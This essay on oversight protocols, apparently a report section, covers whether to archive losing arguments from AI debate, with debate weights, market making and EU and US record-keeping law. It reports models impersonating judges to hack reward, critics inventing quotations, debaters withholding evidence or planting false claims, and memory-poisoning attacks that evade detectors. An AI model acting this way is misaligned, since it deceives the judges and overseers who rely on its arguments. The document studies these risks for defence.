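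Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim. Any 17 of the 66 form a sensitive set, because without them only 49 remain, which is less than half. Each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, so the total weight, ρ, is 66/17, or about 3.9. If she says 50 of 99, each of the 50 is a sensitive set by itself and has a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. Bob picks sub-claims in proportion to their weights, so when Alice's conclusion is false, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim.

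He has to follow a false sub-claim at every level. In a debate with d levels, his chance of doing so is at least 1/ρᵈ, so catching a false claim can take on the order of ρᵈ debates. With ρ = 4 and three levels, each debate has at least a 1/64 chance of catching it, and 191 debates are enough for a 95% chance. With ρ = 50 and three levels, reaching 95% could take about 374,000 debates. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgment only by asking for individual judgments.

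Their guarantee holds for each question separately, unlike that of prover-estimator debate. Bob also only needs to understand how the conclusion depends on the sub-claims, not which of them are false.

### Which sub-claims to keep and watch

The following uses of ρ are inferences, since Li and colleagues did not study stored debates.

An archive could also use the weights that guide Bob's choice to decide which sub-claims to record and watch first, starting with the most sensitive. In the 50-of-99 argument, the retraction of any supporting paper would reverse the conclusion, so each of those papers is a supporting assumption and should have its own watch condition. In the 66-of-99 argument, a single retraction changes nothing, so one watch condition for the group would do, such as "ten of these papers have been retracted".

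An operator should also keep arguments that lost because they were too sensitive. Under the protocol, a correct 50-of-99 argument loses immediately, although nobody has found anything wrong with it. If the record lists sensitivity as the reason for rejection, a later judge with time to check all 50 papers can settle the question.

A debater can lose this game while being right about the main claim. Suppose 65 of the 99 papers support the claim and Alice mistakenly counts 66. Her conclusion is correct, but Bob has a 1 in 66 chance of picking the paper she got wrong. An operator might run 16 debates, which would catch a false two-thirds claim about 99% of the time. Bob would then have about a 22% chance of picking that paper at least once. If he did, the judge would correctly reject Alice's sub-claim, and she would lose. The record should therefore state that the judge found one sub-claim false,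 and leave open whether the conclusion is false too.

### Saving the debater

A later judge may want to ask about a sub-claim that the transcript barely mentions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to question a saved model. A verifier stores a snapshot of the model's state, asks a question, restores the snapshot and asks another. The model has no memory of the first question, so it cannot adapt its second answer to it. Unlike debate, the method does not assume that one of two models is truthful. In a test with an image classifier like the one in the original debate experiment, the verifier needed about 76 queries to check a computation that made up to 67 million queries.

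Guan and colleagues rewind a model during a single check. An operator could extend this by saving each debater at the time of the ruling, so that a new judge could question it years later. The operator would need to control the machine that runs the model, and the method fails if the model can store notes outside the snapshot. The guarantee also applies only to computations whose result stays the same when a small share of the answers are wrong, so it would not cover the 50-of-99 case well.

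### What training does to the arguments

The debaters in these protocols would normally learn from the rulings. An August 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues showed that debate reduces reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes. When trained with a judge alone, their model learned to add comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and was doing so about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

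Models trained through debate did not develop this habit, and the judge kept reasoning through both sides' points. Debate also closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training on the judge's rulings and training on known answers. These results are encouraging for an archive that depends on reasoned rulings, though the experiment covered only mathematics.

Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. It learned to object to ambiguities in the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic also invented quotations from the solution. An archive of such a critic's failed objections would contain many worthless ones, and an objection would be only weak evidence that something was wrong.

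In early runs without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. The researchers then limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which kept training stable but left little room to explain a subtle error. An operator could let the critic submit a longer version that the judge does not see. But if the reward does not depend on that version, training gives the critic no incentive to make it accurate.

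### Rewards that change after the ruling

The same problem affects everything a debater writes for later readers. In Kenton and colleagues' training runs, a debater who lost with a correct argument received no more reward than one who lost equally badly with a false argument, and later proof that the first debater was right would not have changed its reward.

Suppose a debater can choose between two arguments. A polished one has a 60% chance of persuading today's judge and a 30% chance of surviving a later check. A plainer one has chances of 40% and 80%. If the ruling settles the reward, the polished argument pays better. If a share λ of the reward depends on the later check, the two are worth

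polished: 0.6(1 − λ) + 0.3λ
plain: 0.4(1 − λ) + 0.8λ.

The plain argument pays better once λ is above 2/7, or about 29%.

A delayed reward may also have worse effects. If another model does the later check, the debater may learn to write arguments that exploit that model's weaknesses. If a case can reopen only on new evidence, the debater has a reason to hold some back.

It may also plant many false claims in the hope that one succeeds. If each has a 2% chance of fooling the later judge, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is about 64%. A penalty for every stored claim would discourage this. If a successful claim earns 1 point and storing any claim deducts 0.05, a claim with a 2% chance of success loses 0.03 on average, while one with a 40% chance gains 0.35. But the penalty would also discourage honest claims that are unlikely to be true. In the invented 3SUM debate, the rejected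 claim had a 2% chance of being true before October 2026, so its author would not have accepted the penalty to store the sketch.

### Market making

In Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020), one model, the market maker, predicts what a human will believe at the end of the procedure. Another, the trader, adds an argument and is rewarded for how far it moves that prediction. They repeat this until the prediction settles. The market maker's reward is delayed until then because it depends on how well its predictions match the human's final belief.

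The market maker therefore has to wait until all the arguments have been made. But its reward depends on what the human believes, and does not change if that belief turns out to be false a year later.

Hubinger recognised that a trader that plans ahead might release information in tiny pieces. Suppose it has two facts, one that would raise the prediction from 50% to 70% and a second that would bring it back to 50%. If it states both at once, the prediction stays at 50%. If it states them in turn and the market maker doesn't anticipate the second, the trader is rewarded for two movements of 20 points. Hubinger proposes training a trader that optimises only for its current step, and using the market maker to help check for signs of longer planning. A debater with a delayed reward could not be trained this way, because it has to look ahead to get the reward.

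Market making would leave a different record from recursive debate. A comment on the proposal gives the example of a judge who can add only two numbers at a time. To settle the sum of 1,024 numbers, a debate can halve the list repeatedly and reach a checkable sum in about ten steps. Market making would need about a thousand steps. Hubinger replied that it could avoid this if arguments may cite the market maker's other predictions. The longer transcript would at least show every addition, most of which the debate would leave unexamined.

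The existing tests don't measure how such rewards change behaviour. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, Holmes built a small working version in 2024 but did not implement the training step. In *From Competition to Coordination* (2025), Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues prompted copies of the same model to play both roles. Qwen models became 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate on average, depending on the question set, while gpt-oss-20B became less accurate on four of five sets. Gho and colleagues assumed that traders act in good faith and did not test deceptive ones.

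These studies give evidence of how debaters exploit a judge when their reward is final once the judge rules. None of them trained debaters on a reward that could change later, so writing for a future judge, holding back evidence and planting claims are only predictions based on the incentives.

### An experiment on delayed reward

Researchers could test these predictions without waiting years. They would give one debater the true answer to a mathematics problem and the other a false one, then have a weak judge rule on the debate. The correct side would lose whenever this judge was wrong. Each debater could also store claims in an archive hidden from the weak judge, and a stronger judge would later review the case using the archive.

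The researchers would train four groups of debaters:

| Group | What determines the reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | The first ruling only |
| 2 | The first ruling and the second judge's verdict |
| 3 | The first ruling and an answer key |
| 4 | As in group 2, minus a fee for each stored claim |

The main result would be the number of correct flips minus the number of wrong flips at the second review. Three further comparisons would separate the predicted effects:

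- **Writing for a future judge:** replace the second judge with a model from another company. If group 2's success falls much more than group 3's, its debaters had learned to persuade one particular judge.
- **Holding back evidence:** show the archive to the first judge. If this improves the rulings much more in group 2 than in group 1, the debaters had probably saved useful evidence for later.
- **Planting claims:** count the stored claims in groups 2 and 4 and check what share of them are correct.

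The experiment would have to be large. If the second judge recovers 20% of the rejected true answers in one group and 25% in the other, the researchers would need about 1,090 rejected true answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the first judge is right 80% of the time, that means about 5,450 debates per group. Training results also vary from run to run, so the researchers would have to train each group several times before attributing a difference to the reward.

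## Costs and dangers of keeping rejected material

In the proposed experiment on delayed reward, the second judge knows that the archive holds claims from a finished debate, but other readers may not. If a search returns a losing argument without the ruling against it, a person or a model may mistake it for good evidence. If the judge was reasonably accurate, most losing sides argued for false claims, and debaters wrote all of these arguments to persuade.

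### Arguments that lose their verdict

An argument can easily become separated from the ruling on it. Many search systems split documents into short passages and return only those that match the query. If the ruling comes at the end of a long transcript, a search on the argument's subject may return the argument without the ruling.

Kwon (2026) tested a related kind of loss in *Reclaim Evaluation*. In one problem, a model had to add up the cost of 7 notebooks at $4 each and 9 pens at $2 each. Kwon inserted the false claim that the pens cost $27, and the model arrived at $55 instead of $46. The model's work was then carried into a new session in a short note, and there the model learned which step was wrong but not the right answer.

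When the note kept only the wrong conclusion, four of the eight models tested confidently repeated it, though they declined to answer when the note was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models declined in both cases, but when the interface gave them no way to decline, they gave the old wrong answer 72% to 100% of the time. Telling the model that wrote the notes to keep the source figures and drop the conclusion let models recover the right answer in 49% to 88% of cases, and in all cases when a stronger model wrote the notes. Padding the old note to the length of the new one did not help.

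Kwon removed the working, whereas a losing argument in an archive is more likely to be separated from its verdict, so this is only indirect evidence about archives. It does suggest storing the claim, the evidence and the ruling as one unit that every search returns whole. An agent that reads the archive should also be able to refer doubtful cases to a person. In Kwon's tests on a customer-service-style task, the strongest models took a harmful action at most 7% of the time when they could do this. When they couldn't, three of the four made the error.

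### Planted claims

In a memory poisoning attack, someone hides false or harmful content in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, so that the agent saves it and acts on it later. The attacker needs to succeed only once. An archive of rejected positions is especially vulnerable because it accepts claims that have already failed. If a debater quotes a poisoned web page and loses, the quotation still goes into the archive.

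In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran 3,240 test cases on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B. They checked whether a planted claim reached the agent's memory, and then whether it influenced the agent in a later session. The last column below is calculated from their rates for each type of attack.

| Agent | Planted claims that reached memory | Stored claims that influenced a later session | Planted claims that did both |
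|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34% | 17% | About 5% |
| HERMES | 67% | 65% | About 43% |

HERMES saves material more freely and loads its memory into every new session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the agent runs a search. This is a reason to keep rejected material in an archive that a reviewer must choose to open, rather than one that agents read by default.

Dash and colleagues also tested four detectors designed for prompt injection, a similar attack that hides instructions in the text a model is reading. The best caught 68% of the poisoning attempts and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless material. It caught 84% of attempts with telltale signs such as explicit instructions, but only 42.5% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. A false argument from a debate would look more like these ordinary entries. The researchers retrained or adapted three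 of the detectors for memory poisoning, but none of the three then caught more than 62%.

These rates come from a single model, and in some tests the researchers supplied the poisoned text instead of having the agent find it, so success rates in real use could be quite different. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about an attack published in 2025, whose developers reported getting planted content into memory more than 95% of the time, largely in idealised settings. But defences also look weak in *MemPoison* (2026), which covers several families of models and reports that defences applied when an agent saves something become much less effective against indirect attacks.

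Dash and colleagues recommend recording where each entry came from and quarantining entries from untrusted sources, but they tested neither measure. For a debate archive, recording where entries came from would mean marking which sentences a debater wrote and which it copied from outside.

### Rejected text in training data

Companies often train new models on text that older models produced. If that text includes a debate archive, a new model may learn false arguments along with true ones, particularly if somebody has removed the rulings to save space. The size of this effect is unknown, but the risk is greater than with ordinary discarded text because the archived arguments were good enough to keep.

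Training a model on archived transcripts and rulings can also make its later reviews of those cases unreliable. The model may repeat a ruling it memorized instead of judging the case again, and the operator would then mistake its agreement for independent confirmation. To prevent this, the operator can keep the archive out of training data and record which models have had access to it.

### What EU law requires

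The EU's AI Act will require operators of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to keep records. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, in the text published by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use a system, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record keeping*.

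These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. The National Law Review gives medical devices and machinery as examples.

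A company could meet the logging duty without keeping a usable account of the losing side. Janssen points out that the wording of Article 12 does not require a log to show how events relate to one another. A log that only lists events may therefore satisfy part of the duty without showing whether a person could have intervened, which is a central concern of the Act's separate article on human oversight.

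The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, lets organisations keep personal data only for as long as their purpose requires, and gives people a right to have it erased in many circumstances. Suppose two models debate whether to shortlist a job applicant, and the losing side argues that she exaggerated her qualifications. The archive then contains an accusation against a named person that the debate's judge found unconvincing. The operator may need that record if she later complains of discrimination, but she has a strong reason to want it deleted.

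Article 19 partly resolves this conflict, because its six-month minimum doesn't apply where other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. The article also doesn't authorise an operator to keep everything for longer. After six months, the operator needs a reason to keep the accusation, and the possibility that it might be useful one day is a weak reason.

### The order to preserve ChatGPT logs

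A lawsuit can override an operator's plans to delete data. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for training its models on their articles, and alleged that people used ChatGPT to read the articles without paying. In January 2025 they asked the court to make OpenAI keep all its output logs. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused, but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted.

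On 13 May 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it.

*How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (OpenAI, 2025) says that OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days. OpenAI objected that the publishers had no evidence that deleted chats contained more of their articles than the tens of billions of chats it already kept. It also argued that complying would take months of engineering work and break its promises to users, who confide in ChatGPT about money, illness and relationships.

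Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang stressed at a hearing in May that the order was "not forever" and that the chats would not become public. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users delete chats because they used the model to infringe copyright.

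The two sides then negotiated the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), which ended the duty to preserve new logs on 26 September. OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were. OpenAI said it stored the preserved data separately and that only a small, audited legal and security team could open it.

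Other logs did leave OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) describes an order to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang also ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million more logs and parts of its president's journal.

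PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a brief in which the company says its expert found only 24 verbatim copies in 20 million chats, or about one in 830,000. The figure comes from one side, and the court has yet to decide the case. OpenAI had earlier offered a sample of the chats it kept in the ordinary course of business. If the 20 million came from those, the figure doesn't show whether Stein was right about the deleted ones.

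Deleting material also has legal risks. In July 2026 the publishers asked the court to penalise OpenAI for allegedly hiding and destroying evidence, according to ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026). Maatman, Donoho and Ryan, in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, advise companies to build systems that can pause deletion for a particular user, region or product. An operator with such controls could preserve the disputed debates without pausing deletion across the whole archive.

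### Costs to people

Storing text takes few resources compared with reviewing it. If an operator keeps 10,000 rejected positions and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each, reading them all takes 2,500 hours, more than a year's work for one person. If reviewers read only the records whose watch conditions have been triggered, and 2% are triggered in a year, the work falls to 50 hours for that year.

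People may also write less frankly if they expect outsiders to read their words. Judges already hold back dissents that would lose them their colleagues' goodwill, and the order for the OpenAI president's journal shows that private notes can end up with the writer's opponents. OpenAI argued that people use ChatGPT more freely when they control what it keeps. This is plausible, but it is a litigant's claim and has no measurement behind it here. Models have no careers to protect, so the problem mainly affects the human experts and reviewers who add objections. An operator could record an expert's speciality instead of a name, so that a later judge could still tell how much weight the objection deserves.

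Keeping the losing side also makes a ruling feel less final. Anyone who dislikes the ruling can search the archive for grounds to challenge it, and repeated reopening introduces new errors. Meanwhile, the people affected may put off plans that depend on the ruling.

### The case for deletion

Deleting a rejected argument prevents it from misleading an agent, leaking, or contaminating a training set. Ryan Kriger, a University of Vermont lecturer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*, argues that a company that cared about privacy would collect less data and keep it only as long as it needed to. For many questions, a better model could hold a new debate next year and find the losing argument again without the archive.

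These dangers also reduce the value of keeping a record. In the earlier example of the reopening rule, the record was worth at most 0.15. If keeping it brings a 0.1% chance of a leak that would do 200 units of harm, the expected loss is 0.2, which is more than the record is worth, so the operator should delete it.

Organizations should fix their deletion schedule in advance. If staff choose case by case, they may remove records that would embarrass them, and a court may suspect that they did. Deletion also has to reach every copy. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in AI agents, describes how deleted content can survive in summaries, search indexes and cached prompts. Of the 435 works reviewed, 66 dealt with forgetting and only 27 with rolling a system back to an earlier state. The survey also cites tests of whether a change to one memory reaches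 the others that depend on it. Memory systems scored 3% on one task and 1% on another.

### Choosing what to keep

Keeping summaries instead of transcripts limits how much an archive contains, sealing it limits who can read it, and an expiry date limits how long it lasts. An operator can combine these measures because each limits something different.

| Option | What it preserves | Main risks |
|---|---|---|
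| Full transcript | Every argument, including those nobody examined | Holds the most personal data; takes longest to read; false arguments can surface without the ruling |
| Structured summary | The claim, key evidence, reason for rejection and supporting assumptions | Its writer may misstate the losing side or leave out the point that later matters |
| Sealed archive | Whatever the operator puts in it, for approved reviewers only | Nobody may think to look; a court can still order disclosure |
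| Fixed expiry | Everything, until the chosen date | An assumption may fail the day after; copies may survive |

For a low-stakes answer, such as a restaurant recommendation, it is usually best to keep a summary of a few lines until the answer stops being useful. The operator can delete the transcript at once, and can skip the summary too if the answer is trivial and easy to work out again.

A ruling with serious consequences, such as a refusal of medical benefits, justifies keeping both a structured summary and the full transcript. Reviewers would search the summaries, which contain the ruling and its watch conditions. The transcript and its sources would go into a sealed archive, separate from training data and from the memory that agents use in their daily work. Only named reviewers could open the archive, and the system would log each time they did.

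The expiry date should depend on how long the ruling can still affect someone or be challenged. For a high-risk system in the EU, the minimum is usually six months. If the ruling still matters then, a reviewer could extend the date by recording the reason and removing personal details a future judge would not need.
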